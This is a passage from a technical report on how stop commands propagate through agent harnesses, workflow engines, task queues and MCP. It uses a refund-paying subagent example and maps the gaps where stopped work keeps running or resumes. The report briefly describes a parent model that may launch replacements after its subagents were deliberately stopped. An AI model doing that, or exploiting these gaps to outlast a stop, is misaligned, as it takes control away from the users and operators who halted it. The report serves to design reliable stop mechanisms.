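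Python's asyncio offers both styles, and with the older one, a stop can fail to cancel running tasks. Suppose the harness starts the four subagents with `gather`, which runs several tasks and collects their results. One subagent fails because the payment company rejects a refund. By default, `gather` passes the error to the harness immediately, while the other three subagents keep paying. If the user then presses a stop button that cancels the `gather`, it has no effect because the `gather` already counts as finished. With a `TaskGroup`, added in Python 3.11, the failure would cancel the other three subagents, and the harness would wait for them to end.

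Python's `TaskGroup` originally had no direct way to cancel the whole group. The Python 3.14 manual suggests adding a task that raises an error on purpose and then ignoring the error. Python's developers have since added a `cancel` method.

In Trio, a task can receive its parent's nursery and start new tasks there as siblings. The new tasks follow the nursery's cancellation rules, not those of the task that started them. If a refund subagent starts an address-lookup helper in the harness's nursery, cancelling the subagent alone leaves the helper running. If cancelling the subagent should also cancel its helpers, the subagent has to open its own nursery and start them there.

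### A cancel scope with four workers

A cancel scope is a block of code that a program can cancel as a whole, on request or at a deadline. The following pseudocode, modelled on Trio, puts the four refund subagents in one scope. Times are in seconds from the start of the job.

```
with cancel_scope(deadline = 600) as job:     # the stop button calls job.cancel()
    with task_group() as group:
        repeat 4 times: group.start(worker)
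show("All four workers have ended")

function worker():
    while there is a request in the queue:
        request = queue.take()
        stage = "not paid"
        try:
            amount = ask_model(request)       # waits, so it can be cancelled
            check_rules(amount)               # calculates, so it can't
            stage = "unknown"
            pay(request, amount)              # waits, so it can be cancelled
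            stage = "paid"
            queue.mark_done(request)
        on Cancelled:
            with cancel_scope(timeout = 5, shield = True):
                save(request, stage)
            raise Cancelled again
```

The user presses stop at second 300, and the harness immediately calls `job.cancel()`. Two workers are waiting for the model, and a third is waiting for the payment company's reply. The fourth already has the model's answer and is next to run, starting with a three-second rule check.

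Trio runs one task at a time and switches to another only when the current one reaches a waiting operation. The rule check contains none, so it holds up all four workers for three seconds. At second 303 the fourth worker calls `pay`, which raises the exception before it sends anything. The worker had changed the label just before the call, so it saves "unknown" even though no payment was sent. This is a safer mistake than recording "not paid" when money has moved.

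While that save is waiting for the database, the other three workers get their turn and receive the exception. The two that were waiting for the model save their requests as "not paid". The third saves "unknown", because it has already sent its payment instruction.

The saves overlap, so if each takes a second, all four workers end at about second 304. The task group waits for all four, so the message that they have ended can't appear earlier. A programmer can shorten the delay by adding zero-second waits to the rule check, which let Trio deliver the exception.

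Shielding keeps the cancellation from interrupting the cleanup it triggered. Without the shield, Trio would cancel `save` too, because `save` waits inside a cancelled scope, and the shop would lose the record. The shield needs its own time limit, here 5 seconds, because otherwise an unresponsive database could hold up the stop forever.

The deadline ends the job if it gets stuck and nobody presses stop. The job should take about 500 seconds, so a 600-second deadline leaves some room. One limit for the whole block is more reliable than a limit on each network operation. *timeouts and cancellation for humans* gives the example of a popular Python library for web requests, whose timeout restarts whenever data arrives, so a faulty server that sends one byte every 10 seconds can keep a request open indefinitely.

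Cancelling the cancel scope leaves the 76 waiting refunds in the durable queue and doesn't stop the export script, which is a separate process. A complete stop needs a cancel scope for the tasks, a control group or job object for the processes, and a separate instruction to the queue.

### Where cancellation arrives late or not at all

Trio can cancel a task only at a checkpoint, a point where the task also lets other tasks run. Every waiting function that Trio provides contains a checkpoint, and ordinary functions contain none. If cancellation comes after the last checkpoint in a block, the block completes as usual. Trio therefore records both whether somebody requested cancellation (`cancel_called`) and whether the cancellation interrupted the block (`cancelled_caught`). A harness that treats `cancel_called` as proof that the work stopped will sometimes report that it prevented a refund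 that went through.

Libraries also differ in how often they deliver the request. Trio uses level-triggered cancellation, which raises the exception at every checkpoint until the task leaves the cancelled scope. Asyncio is edge-triggered, so it normally raises the exception once per request. Suppose a worker responds to cancellation by sending a closing message to a payment server that has stopped responding. Trio raises the exception again when the worker tries to send the message, so the worker ends. Asyncio doesn't raise it again, so the worker can wait forever.

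AnyIO's *Cancellation and timeouts*, the guide to a library that brings Trio's model to asyncio, warns that some asyncio code isn't written to handle repeated delivery of a cancellation. One standard component holds back cancellation until it has regained a lock, and under repeated delivery it can loop and waste processor time. Repeated delivery is still the better default for agents, since wasted processor time does less harm than a worker that never ends.

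A blocking call on a worker thread is harder to stop. A thread is a separate line of execution inside a process, and programs use threads for functions that wait without checking for cancellation, such as those in an old payment library. Threads share memory and locks, so killing one halfway through an update could leave data half changed or a lock closed that other threads need. AnyIO's guide states that threads "cannot be forcibly killed", so a program can either wait for the thread to finish or stop waiting and let it run. Trio waits by default, which delays the stop but keeps Trio's report of it accurate. With the option `abandon_on_cancel`, Trio stops waiting, as does asyncio's `to_thread` when cancelled. The thread keeps running in both cases, so a refund can go out after the task that requested it has ended.

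ConnectOnion's *Stop Is a Process-Tree Operation* describes how this happened in an agent framework. An operator approved a shell command that waited for 120 seconds, then pressed Stop. The browser soon showed the command as interrupted, but the shell and its child process were still running. The framework had put the command on a thread, and Stop only made it ignore the thread's later output. In the repaired version, hosted agents start the shell in a new session and check for a stop while they collect its output. They then send SIGTERM to the whole process group and, after a short wait, SIGKILL. This works because the operating system can safely end a process from outside, but not a thread. A risky blocking call, such as one to the old payment library, is therefore better run in its own process.

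JavaScript has a similar gap. A promise, an object that stands for a result that will arrive later, has no cancel method. A common way to add a time limit is to race the promise against a timer. If the timer finishes first, the program moves on, but the work behind the promise continues and can still pay the refund. To stop the work itself, the program has to pass an `AbortSignal`, JavaScript's equivalent of a cancellation token, to a function that supports one. The built-in `fetch` function drops its network request when the signal fires, but the payment company may already have received the request.

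### How the mechanisms compare

In the table, a detached child is either a process that has started its own session or a task that a program started outside the block or without the token. The last column is the same in every row because none of these mechanisms can recall a payment or an email that has left the machine.

| Mechanism | Current step | Children | Detached children | Cleanup | Effects already sent |
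|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-C (SIGINT) | Ends unless the program catches, blocks or ignores the signal | The same, if they are in the foreground group | Run on | If the program has a handler | Remain |
| SIGKILL to one process | Ends | Usually run on | Run on | None | Remain |
| SIGTERM, then SIGKILL, to a process group | Ends | End if they are in the group | Run on | Until the SIGKILL | Remain |
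| `cgroup.kill` | Ends | End | End unless moved to another control group | None | Remain |
| `cgroup.freeze` | Pauses | Pause | Pause unless moved to another control group | Possible after unfreezing | Remain |
| systemd's default stop | Ends | End | End unless moved to another control group | Until the timeout | Remain |
| Terminating a Windows job | Ends | End unless they broke away | End unless they broke away | None | Remain |
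| Go context or .NET token | Ends when the code checks | End if they received it and check it | Run on | Whatever the code provides | Remain |
| asyncio task group | Ends at the next wait unless the code suppresses the exception | The same | Run on | Yes, but it can hang | Remain |
| Trio or Kotlin scope | Ends at the next checkpoint | The same | Run on | Yes, if shielded | Remain |
| JavaScript `AbortSignal` | Ends if the function supports it | End if they received it and support it | Run on | Whatever the code provides | Remain |

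## How workflow engines stop parent and child tasks

Killing a process ends its work only if nothing starts that work again. A workflow engine records each step of a long job so that it can resume the job after a crash, and it does the same when someone kills the process. Companies use workflow engines for orders, payments and data processing, and some also run AI agents on them.

Suppose the shop runs the refund job on Temporal, a widely used engine. The parent agent is a workflow, code that decides which step comes next, and each of the four subagents is a child workflow. Steps that reach outside the engine, such as calling the model or paying a customer, are activities. Workers, ordinary programs on the shop's machines, run the code for both workflows and activities. The Temporal service runs separately and keeps an event history, a log of every step and its result. The 76 waiting refunds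 stay in the shop's own queue.

If an administrator sends SIGKILL to every worker at second 300, the refunds stop only until the workers restart. The workers then rerun the workflow code but take the results of completed steps from the event history, so each subagent continues where it was. A payment that was in progress has no recorded result. Temporal's *Activity Execution* explains that the service can't directly detect that a worker has lost an activity, so it waits for the activity's time limit and then retries. That retry can refund a customer twice. To stop the job permanently, someone has to stop it in the engine's records.

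### Cancelling and terminating

Temporal has two commands for stopping a workflow. Cancelling sends the workflow a request to stop, and the programmer decides what the workflow does in response. It might, for example, return a refund request to the queue. Terminating closes the workflow immediately without running any of its code. Temporal's *Cancellation and termination* recommends termination as the fallback for a workflow that can't respond to cancellation, perhaps because of a bug or because no worker is running. Temporal records either command in the event history, along with who gave it and why, so restarting the workers doesn't undo it.

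As in Trio, cleanup needs protection from the cancellation that precedes it. A cancellation request cancels the token that the workflow's activities use by default, so a cleanup activity needs a separate token. Temporal's *Cancellation* shows an example in .NET.

A cancelled workflow can also end with the status "Completed". Temporal's *Cancel a Workflow* says the programmer chooses between the two statuses. If the refund parent responds to the cancellation request by writing a summary and returning normally, Temporal lists it as completed, even though 76 customers are still unpaid. A monitoring program that searches for cancelled workflows would miss it.

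### From the stop button to the payment

The stop button sends the Temporal service a request to cancel the parent. The call returns once the service receives the request, so its return doesn't mean that any work has stopped. A worker then runs the parent's code, which passes the request to the four subagents, and each subagent passes it to the activity it is waiting for.

A cancellation request is most likely to get lost at this last step, when the service has to deliver it to a running activity. Traditionally, the service could do so only by replying to the activity's heartbeat, a short message showing that it is still running. An activity that sends no heartbeats therefore never receives the request and runs to completion. If each payment is a separate activity, at most 4 more refunds go through. If each subagent is instead written as one long activity that takes refund requests from the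 queue in a loop, the four subagents would pay all 80 refunds.

Heartbeats can also be too far apart. The Java library sends them once a minute if the programmer hasn't set a heartbeat timeout, according to an answer in *Activity Cancellation Heartbeat* on Temporal's forum. Four looping subagents pay another 24 refunds in that minute. Version 1.36 of the Java library, which Temporal released in June 2026, partly fixes this. It gives an activity a cancellation token that works without heartbeats, but the server must be recent enough and the activity still has to check the token.

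An activity can also catch the cancellation request and keep running. Temporal delivers only one such request to each activity, so pressing stop again has no effect on an activity that ignored the first.

Temporal has no control over programs that an activity started. In *How Do I Terminate All Tasks in an Activity?*, a user cancelled an activity that had started a script, and the script's output kept appearing on the console. The advice was to catch the cancellation in the activity and end the script from there. The refund job needs to end its export script the same way, preferably by sending a signal to the script's whole process group.

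### When the parent closes first

A parent can close while its children are still running. Temporal's parent close policy determines what happens to them, and the programmer can set it separately for each child. Temporal's *Parent Close Policy* lists three values: Terminate (the default), Request Cancel and Abandon.

Suppose the stop button terminates the parent refund task at second 300, so the parent cannot pass a cancellation request to its child tasks. Each payment is a separate activity that sends no heartbeats.

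| Parent close policy | The four subagents | Refunds paid | What the records show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminate | Close immediately, with no cleanup | 120 to 124 | Up to 4 payments may have no recorded result |
| Request Cancel | Receive a request and can clean up | 120 to 124, or up to 200 if their code ignores the request | Each subagent can record what it did |
| Abandon | Run on | 200, by second 500 | Complete, but no parent remains to collect the results |

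When the subagents cooperate, Terminate prevents no more refunds than Request Cancel does. After Terminate, a payment already under way can still go through, but no workflow remains to mark the request as done in the queue. If another worker later takes that request from the queue, the shop may pay the refund twice. Request Cancel is therefore the better choice for the refund subagents, although it relies on their code, and Temporal doesn't terminate a subagent that fails to respond.

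The parent close policy also applies when nobody has pressed stop. According to a reply in *Parent and child workflow close policy*, the reason for closing makes no difference, so the policy applies when a parent finishes normally, fails or times out. If the refund parent is meant to start its subagents and then exit, the default would kill them as soon as the parent exited. The builder would have to choose Abandon to keep them running, but a later stop command from the user would then have no parent to act on.

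Temporal limits the size of a workflow's event history, so a long workflow may periodically restart itself with an empty history, using a feature called Continue-As-New. Temporal's *Child Workflows* warns that running children don't carry over to the new run. Under the default policy, a long-running parent agent that restarts this way stops its own subagents.

### Cancelling a child directly

A parent can also cancel a child while staying open, for instance to stop one subagent that keeps choosing wrong amounts. In Temporal's TypeScript library, the parent does this by cancelling the scope that contains the child. Cancelling the whole parent cancels its outermost scope, so the request normally reaches all four subagents the same way. The parent close policy applies only to children still running when the parent closes.

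A second setting, the cancellation type, determines whether the parent sends the request and how long it waits afterwards. It has four values:

- Abandon sends no request, so the child runs on.
- Try Cancel sends the request and lets the parent continue immediately.
- Wait Cancellation Requested makes the parent wait for confirmation that the request arrived.
- Wait Cancellation Completed makes the parent wait until the child has ended.

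With Try Cancel, a child may never receive the cancellation request if its parent exits before delivery, according to Temporal's *ChildWorkflowCancellationType*. The page recommends combining Try Cancel with the Request Cancel policy. Under the default policy, Temporal instead terminates the child, which then doesn't get the cleanup time the programmer intended.

The TypeScript defaults are safer. Temporal's *Child Workflows* guide for that language lists them as Wait Cancellation Completed and the Terminate policy. The parent asks its subagents to stop, waits for them to end, and then closes, which terminates any child it didn't wait for. This resembles sending SIGTERM and then SIGKILL, but with no timeout in between. Temporal's *Enumeration* of the cancellation types notes that a child may ignore the request and complete successfully. A subagent that does this can hold the parent open until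 it finishes all its refunds, so the end of the wait doesn't prove that the request prevented anything.

Activities also have a cancellation type, and in .NET the default sends the request without waiting for the activity to respond. This can make the whole job look finished too early. Suppose a subagent has just started a payment when the cancellation request arrives at second 300. It requests cancellation of the payment activity and closes at second 301 without waiting. The parent has waited for all four subagents, so it closes at second 302, but the payment reaches its commit point at second 306. Setting the payment activity to Wait Cancellation Completed as well prevents this, because the subagent then waits for the activity to respond before closing.

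### Pausing a workflow

Temporal can also pause a workflow, but its *Workflow Pause* limits each pause to one workflow, so pausing the refund parent leaves all four subagents paying. For a stop button to hold everything and then ask the user what to cancel, the harness has to pause all five workflows one by one. Even then, payments that have already started continue, and Temporal doesn't show when the last of them has finished.

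When a workflow is paused, termination takes effect immediately, but cancellation waits until someone resumes the workflow. Resuming also lets waiting retries start again, so a refund could go out before the workflow has handled the cancellation. If the user answers "cancel all of it", the harness should first revoke the subagents' access to the payment tool, then resume them so they can clean up.

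### What other engines do with a running step

AWS Step Functions, Apache Airflow, Argo Workflows and Azure Durable Functions all stop scheduling new steps when someone stops a workflow, but they differ in how they treat a step that is already running.

In Azure Durable Functions, terminating an orchestration (Microsoft's word for a workflow) lets its activities run to completion, and the engine ignores their results. This matters most when the orchestration queues its work in advance. If it queued all 200 refunds as parallel activities at the start, terminating it at second 300 could still let the 76 waiting refunds go out.

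In Step Functions, what a stop does to a running step depends on where the step runs. Many steps are Lambda functions, short programs that Amazon runs on request for up to 15 minutes each. According to AWS's *Parallel workflow state*, nobody can stop a running Lambda function. A function that pays one refund does little damage in that time, but four functions that loop through the queue would pay all 80. If the shop runs these steps on its own workers, each worker's next heartbeat returns an error, which signals that its branch has stopped.

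Step Functions can also start a job in another Amazon service and wait for it to finish. When someone stops the workflow, the engine makes a "best-effort attempt" to cancel that job. According to AWS's *Discover service integration patterns in Step Functions*, the attempt can fail if the service is temporarily down or the workflow lacks permission to cancel the job. The shop could give a workflow permission to start exports but not to stop them, and discover the mistake only in an emergency. The reply to the stop command wouldn't reveal the mistake, because according to AWS's *StopExecution* it contains only the time of the stop. The command doesn't work on Express workflows, a cheaper kind that runs for at most five minutes.

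Argo Workflows runs each step in its own container on a cluster of machines. To stop a workflow, it sends SIGTERM to the running containers and SIGKILL to any still running after a grace period, normally 30 seconds. Its `stop` command also runs the workflow's exit handler, a final step that could return requests to the queue, while its `terminate` command skips the handler.

Airflow, which companies mainly use for data processing, has no cancelled state, so a user stops a workflow by marking it as failed. Airflow then signals the running tasks to end and skips the ones that haven't started. One user complained in *Why doesn't Airflow have a cancelled state for DAG runs/TaskInstance?* that this makes cancelled and failed runs hard to tell apart. A user who marks a single task can choose to extend the mark to tasks before or after it in the workflow and to the same task in past and future runs.

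### Telling a stop from a restart

Much of Airflow's work happens in other systems, such as a database service that runs a query for an hour. To avoid tying up a worker, Airflow can defer the task by handing the wait to a small program called a trigger. An older bugfix addressed deferred tasks that Airflow failed to cancel when a user marked the workflow as failed.

Ending the trigger still didn't end the query. Cancelling the query in the trigger's cleanup method would have stopped healthy work at every software update, because that method runs every time the trigger exits. As the developer kaxil (2026) pointed out, this includes updates, when the trigger moves to another process and keeps watching the same query. In April 2026, Airflow's developers added a separate method, `on_kill`, that runs only when a user acts on the task.

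An agent's harness must also distinguish a user's stop from a restart. If it resumes tasks after every shutdown, it can revive refunds the user stopped, as OpenClaw's recovery procedure might, but it will lose hours of work whenever an engineer installs an update if it never resumes them. The harness must therefore record the user's stop separately and check that record before resuming anything.

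### Nested workflows and BPMN

A workflow can start another workflow, much as an agent can start a subagent, and engines differ in whether stopping the parent also stops the child. When a parent is stopped, Step Functions tries to stop the child too if the parent was waiting for it, but lets the child keep running if the parent had started it and moved on. Airflow and Argo treat the child as a separate job, so someone has to stop it separately. Azure also leaves nested orchestrations running, though Microsoft's newer client library has an option to terminate them along with the parent.

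In Business Process Model and Notation (BPMN), a standard for drawing processes that several engines can run directly, the designer sets the scope of a stop by choosing where to place a terminate end event in the diagram. When the process reaches that event, every other active step at that level ends without cleanup. If the event is inside a subprocess, only that subprocess ends, and the process around it continues.

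A cancel end event goes further, but it works only in a subprocess that the designer has marked as a transaction. The engine ends the steps still in progress, runs any compensation steps attached to completed work, and follows a separate path drawn for cancellations. If the whole refund job were one transaction with a compensation step for each payment, cancelling it at second 300 would try to charge 120 customers again. This would probably alarm a user who typed "stop" because the remaining refunds looked wrong. BPMN at least makes the designer choose between the two events in advance.

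### Steps that start after the stop

A stop command can arrive just as the engine is about to start another task. *Mistral does not cancel the hierarchical workflow execution*, a bug report about OpenStack's workflow engine, includes a log in which the main workflow changes to "CANCELLED" at 14:42:18, its sub-workflow starts one second later, and the main workflow is recorded as a success at 14:43:12.

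Amazon's tool for testing websites under heavy traffic cancels a test in two passes. According to AWS's *Test cancellation workflow*, the first pass stops the running tasks, but the function that launches tasks may still be starting more. Once that function has finished, a second pass stops whatever it launched in the meantime. Disabling the launcher first would be cleaner, and an agent harness can do that by refusing requests for new subagents before it stops the existing ones.

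People can also restart stopped work later. In AWS Step Functions, *RedriveExecution* can resume a failed or stopped workflow from its unsuccessful step up to 14 days later. In Airflow, clearing a task makes it run again, and Argo has a retry command for failed workflows. These commands are useful after a crash, but a colleague who sees a "failed" refund job may restart it without knowing that somebody stopped it on purpose. The Step Functions stop command accepts an optional explanation of up to 32,768 characters, and a harness should always fill it in.

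### Revoking messages in a queue

Stopping all five workflows still leaves the shop's queue full. Celery, a Python system that runs tasks from a queue, has a `revoke` command for removing individual tasks. If each refund were a Celery task with its own ID, the shop could use `revoke` to remove specific refunds.

Revoking a refund that no worker has taken leaves its message in the queue. The command sends the refund's ID to the workers, which add it to a list of revoked tasks. The worker that later takes the message finds the ID on the list and discards the message. Workers normally keep this list in memory. If they all restart before reaching the 76 messages, the list is lost and the refunds go out, unless the shop has configured the workers to save the list to a file.

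Deleting the messages is more permanent but less precise. Celery's `purge` command empties the whole queue, including tasks that belong to other jobs. It also doesn't delete messages that workers have already reserved. Each worker process reserves up to four by default, so with four single-process workers, up to 16 of the 76 refunds could remain after the purge.

An ordinary revocation in Celery doesn't affect a task that a worker has already started. Celery can also send SIGTERM to the process running the task, but its manual reserves this option for administrators dealing with stuck tasks. The process may have moved on to another task by the time the signal arrives, so a stop meant for request 121 could interrupt request 125, or an order that has nothing to do with refunds.

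A task that has already started can also return to the queue. By default, a Celery worker confirms a task just before starting it, so the task is lost if the worker then fails. For important work, programmers often delay that confirmation until the task has finished. If someone then cuts power to the machine at second 300, four refunds are still unconfirmed, and the queue will deliver them to another worker. With Redis, which is often used to store the queue, this happens after an hour by default. There are then 80 refunds waiting instead of 76, and some of the extra four may already have been paid.

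A task keeps its ID when its message returns to the queue or when Celery retries it after an error. The harness should therefore revoke all 80 unfinished refunds, even though only 76 are in the queue when the user types "stop". It should also store the revocation in a database that every worker checks before paying, so that a restart can't erase it.

### Cascading the stop or letting children finish

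The table compares the stop commands with their usual settings.

| Engine and command | Steps already running, in any branch | Nested workflows | Work still waiting | Retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal, cancel | Receive a request at the next heartbeat, or through a token in newer versions | Receive a request | Activities that no worker has taken don't start | None for cancelled activities |
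| Temporal, terminate | May run to their end | Follow the parent close policy | The workflow schedules nothing more | None |
| Step Functions, stop | Lambda functions run on, and the engine tries to cancel jobs it is waiting for | The engine tries to stop those it is waiting for | No new steps start | None, unless someone resumes the workflow |
| Airflow, mark as failed | End after a signal, but outside jobs end only if the task's code cancels them | Run on | The engine skips it | None, unless someone clears the tasks |
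| Argo, stop | End after a signal | Run on | No new steps start, except the exit handler | None, unless someone retries the workflow |
| Azure Durable Functions, terminate | Run to their end | Run on, unless the caller includes them | Activities already queued may run | None |
| Celery, revoke | Run on | Tasks that a task has started run on | Workers discard it if they remember the ID | Discarded too |

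Cascading a stop means passing it from the parent task to all its children. The main reason to do this is that a child usually produces something for its parent. Once the parent has stopped, nothing uses the result, and the shop may not notice that the child is still spending money.

Letting child tasks finish makes sense when the work is short, like a single refund, and interrupting it would leave the outcome unknown. It also avoids stopping shared helpers such as the fraud checker and harmless jobs such as the export.

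The argument for letting a child task finish is weaker for agents than for ordinary workflows. A conventional child workflow runs fixed code, so its programmer can usually say what remains to be done. A subagent chooses its actions as it goes and may start more subagents, so letting it finish could mean ten more seconds or several hours of new decisions. A stop command should therefore let a subagent finish at most the action in progress, such as the current refund, rather than its whole assignment.

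A reasonable default is to send every child a cancellation request, give it time to complete or abandon its current action, and terminate it if it is still running after that. For subagents issuing refunds, 15 seconds would be enough. Temporal has commands for cancelling and terminating, but the builder has to add the deadline. A child that should survive the stop needs its own exemption, because applying Temporal's Abandon policy to every child would leave the subagents issuing refunds running along with the one writing a report.

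## What agent products and protocols say a stop does

Users usually stop an agent by pressing a key or typing a command in a product, and the product's rules determine which work ends. This section compares four products that run subagents: OpenClaw, Anthropic's Claude Code, Nous Research's Hermes Agent, and Cloudflare's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents that run on Cloudflare's servers.

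In the table, queued messages are instructions that the user sent while the agent was busy. They don't include the 76 waiting refunds. Those are in the shop's own queue, and none of these commands can remove them. A parent agent waits for a foreground subagent's result but continues with other work while a background subagent runs. A dash marks a question without a clear answer.

| Command | Current tool call | Queued messages | Foreground subagents | Background subagents | Scheduled work |
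|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, Stop on one run | Ends | Stay | End | End | — |
| OpenClaw, `/stop` in the chat | Ends | Deleted | End | End | — |
| OpenClaw, `chat.abort` without a run ID | Ends | — | Run on | Run on | — |
| Claude Code, Esc or Ctrl+C | Ends | — | — | Run on | — |
| Claude Code, leaving a background session | Runs on | Stay | Run on | Run on | Runs on |
| Claude Code, `/stop` | Ends | — | End | — | — |
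| Hermes, `/stop` | May finish first | — | End | End | Runs on |
| Cloudflare, `abortSubAgent` | Ends | Waiting calls fail with an error | End | End | Probably stays |

### How far down the tree a stop reaches

OpenClaw distinguishes a run from a session, which covers the whole conversation and every user request in it. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, stopping the refund run ends its four subagents and everything below them, but doesn't affect the user's other requests. The stop also cancels subagents that haven't started. OpenClaw accepts groups of up to 50 "collectors", which are subagents that work in a group, and by default runs 32 of them at a time. If the refund run used a full group, a stop would end the 32 running collectors and keep the other 18 from starting.

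Typing `/stop` in the chat ends all the session's work, including its subagents, and deletes the queued messages. When a program controls OpenClaw, the result depends on the call it makes. Calling `chat.abort` with a run's ID ends that run and its subagents, but without the ID, the subagents keep running and all 80 unfinished refunds go out. A programmer could easily expect the opposite, because a call that doesn't specify a run looks broader. The `sessions.abort` call stops the subagents of a whole session, but keeps the queued messages unless the program also requests that they be cleared.

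OpenClaw can also work with OpenAI's Codex, whose subagents use Codex's own scheduler instead of OpenClaw's queues. A builder who combines the two has to check how each handles a stop.

In Claude Code, Ctrl+C cancels the current response. Pressing it twice more on an empty prompt exits a background session, but Anthropic notes that exiting never stops the session. A user who presses Ctrl+C three times could therefore interrupt the parent and return to the shell while the subagents keep running. To end the session, the user has to type `/stop`.

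In Hermes, `/stop` ends the session's background subagents and any subagents they are waiting for. According to Nous Research's *Subagent Delegation*, an ordinary message doesn't cancel them. If the user types "please stop the refunds", the subagents keep running unless the parent's model responds by stopping them, which it can do with the tool that started them.

Cloudflare's *Sub-agents* explains that `abortSubAgent`, a function the builder's own code calls, ends one named subagent and everything below it. A stop button for the refund job would therefore have to call it four times.

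### The tool call in progress

When the model in Hermes stops a subagent, the subagent ends at its "next iteration boundary", between one round of tool calls and the next. If one refund is paid per round, at most 4 more go out. But Hermes also lets subagents write and run scripts to do repetitive work without consulting the model each time. If a subagent is running a script that works through the queue, it may not reach the next boundary until the queue is empty. Like Temporal's long activities, the script has to check for a stop before each payment.

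Cloudflare ends the subagent immediately, with no chance to clean up, and any code waiting for its answer receives an error.

### The export and the email

Whether a stop ends the export script depends on how the script started and which agent started it. OpenClaw's stop ends ordinary commands that a run's subagents have left running, even if the subagents have finished. Commands started with the setting `background: true` continue. This is close to the labelling recommended earlier, since the choice is made when the job starts rather than during an emergency.

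Hermes assigns each background process to the agent that started it. If a subagent starts the export, Hermes kills the script when that subagent finishes, unless the subagent first hands it over to the parent. Each subagent can hand over up to three processes. If the parent starts the export, the script keeps running even after the user closes the session. But in Hermes's full-screen terminal interface, `/stop` ends every background process, including the export.

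Scheduled work generally continues after a stop. A job that Hermes has scheduled runs separately from the conversation, so interrupting the parent agent doesn't cancel it. Hermes doesn't allow subagents to schedule jobs, so the user only has to check what the parent scheduled. In Claude Code, a `/loop`, which repeats a task at intervals, continues on schedule after the user leaves the session.

Cloudflare stores a subagent's schedule with the top-level parent, which wakes the subagent at the scheduled time. Its documentation mentions cancelling the schedule when a subagent is destroyed, but not when it is aborted. An aborted subagent would therefore probably still wake and carry out its scheduled task, such as sending an email the next morning.

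On Cloudflare, a subagent can start a long-running workflow that its parent can't automatically list or stop. The builder has to give the subagent a method for stopping the workflow. Calling that method restarts the subagent if it has been aborted, so the stop button should end the workflows before aborting the subagents.

### What can start the work again

OpenClaw's current documentation partly addresses the earlier concern about its recovery procedure. OpenClaw resumes subagents interrupted by a gateway restart if the person who authorised them still has that authority. It doesn't resume work that a user explicitly stopped, so unwanted work risks resuming only if someone kills the gateway instead of using Stop. Resumed subagents check tool calls with uncertain outcomes before they continue, which should reduce the risk of paying a customer twice.

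Hermes never resumes a subagent after a restart. It records the subagent's status as unknown, because it can't prove whether the subagent's outside actions took effect. This is safer for refunds but wastes more work after an ordinary crash.

A stopped subagent's report can also prompt the parent to restart the job. In Hermes, each stopped subagent sends the parent its partial output and a notice that it was interrupted. If the user still has the session open, the notice starts a new turn for the parent's model. After four such notices, the model could treat the interruptions as failures and start four replacements. OpenClaw avoids this by cancelling follow-up turns for the stopped work, while keeping the results for the user to inspect. A harness that sends such notices should at least state in them that the user stopped the work on purpose.

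On Cloudflare, an aborted subagent keeps its stored data and restarts the next time any code calls it. A parent that retries after every error may treat the abort as one, call the subagent again and restart the refunds. Deleting the subagent erases its data but doesn't prevent this, because the next call creates a new one with the same name.

In Claude Code, moving a conversation to the background can cause a shell command to be stopped and later repeated. If a command is running, Claude Code waits about ten seconds, then stops it and moves the conversation. The model has no record that the command started, so it may run the command again. If the command was paying refunds, some customers could receive two. Claude Code waits longer for foreground subagents, but if the user insists on moving at once, the subagents restart from the beginning.

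### The same words for different things

In Claude Code, `/stop` ends a session. In its overview of background sessions, replying `/stop` to an agent stops it, but if the selected row is a shell command, Claude Code passes the text to that command as ordinary input. In OpenClaw, `/stop` ends the session's current work but leaves the conversation open. In Hermes, it ends background subagents and, in one interface, background processes.

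The word "background" is just as unreliable. A stop leaves OpenClaw's background commands running but ends Hermes's background subagents. Claude Code's background sessions continue after a window is closed. Hermes stops a session's background subagents when the last terminal window showing that session exits, but leaves them running when its desktop app is closed.

Hermes distinguishes more clearly between requesting a stop and achieving one. Nous Research's *Public Subagent Lifecycle API*, which describes how plugins control subagents, lists both CANCEL_REQUESTED and CANCELLED among its nine states. A cancel call returns CANCEL_REQUESTED, and the plugin must wait for a final state before reporting that the subagent has ended. OpenClaw reports how many subagents `/stop` ended and how many it failed to end, and treats an incomplete stop as an error.

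Even a final state doesn't guarantee that a subagent's work has stopped. If a background subagent in Hermes makes no progress for a long time, Hermes interrupts it and gives it 120 seconds to respond. If it doesn't, Hermes records it as "stalled" and frees its place for new work, but a payment call stuck inside the subagent might still go through afterward.

### Cancelling a tool call through MCP

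The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools, including tools that other companies run. The agent's harness is the client, and the program that provides the tool is the server. Suppose the refund subagents reach the payment company through an MCP server, and 4 payment calls are in progress when the user types "stop".

The Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (version of 28 July 2026) gives the client two ways to cancel a call. If the server is a program on the same machine, the client sends it a `notifications/cancelled` message with the request's ID and, optionally, a reason. Despite its name, this message only requests cancellation. If the client reaches the server over the web, it closes the connection on which it expected the reply. The server must treat any disconnection as a cancellation, so a broken network connection has the same effect as a stop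 command.

When a server receives a cancellation message, it should stop working on the request, free its resources and send no reply. It may ignore the message if it doesn't recognise the request, has already finished it or can't cancel it. Clients should ignore a reply that arrives after the cancellation.

These rules about replies can cause problems for payments. If the server pays request 121 just before the cancellation arrives, it may send no confirmation, or one that the client ignores. The shop's records then show a cancelled call, although the customer has the money. A harness can log a late confirmation without showing it to the model. It should also check every cancelled call with the payment company.

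Whether the work stops depends on the tool's code. The Model Context Protocol's Ruby library gives each tool a cancellation token to check, much like .NET's, but doesn't force the tool to end. A payment tool that never checks the token will still complete a refund. The library withholds the tool's reply only if the tool has detected the cancellation.

Long calls work differently. With an extension described in Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, the server can answer a tool call with a task ID and continue the work in the background. The task has one of five states:

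- `working` means that the server is processing the request.
- `input_required` means that the server needs something from the client, such as an approval.
- `completed` means that the call returned a result, even if the result is an error from the tool.
- `failed` means that the call broke down with a protocol error.
- `cancelled` means that cancellation took effect before the work was complete.

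To stop a task, the client must send `tasks/cancel` with the task's ID and must not use the ordinary cancellation message. Since the server determines which calls become tasks, a harness that supports the extension needs both methods. If it only closes connections, it can't cancel a call that has already become a task.

The server must acknowledge `tasks/cancel`, but it "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The task may remain in the `working` state after the acknowledgement and later become `completed`. The client may delete all its data about the task as soon as it sends the request. A harness that does so can't check whether the refund went through.

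Each message identifies one request or task, so neither can cancel a whole tree. If the payment server has its own agents working on a refund, it has to pass the cancellation on to them.

### Cancelling another company's agent through A2A

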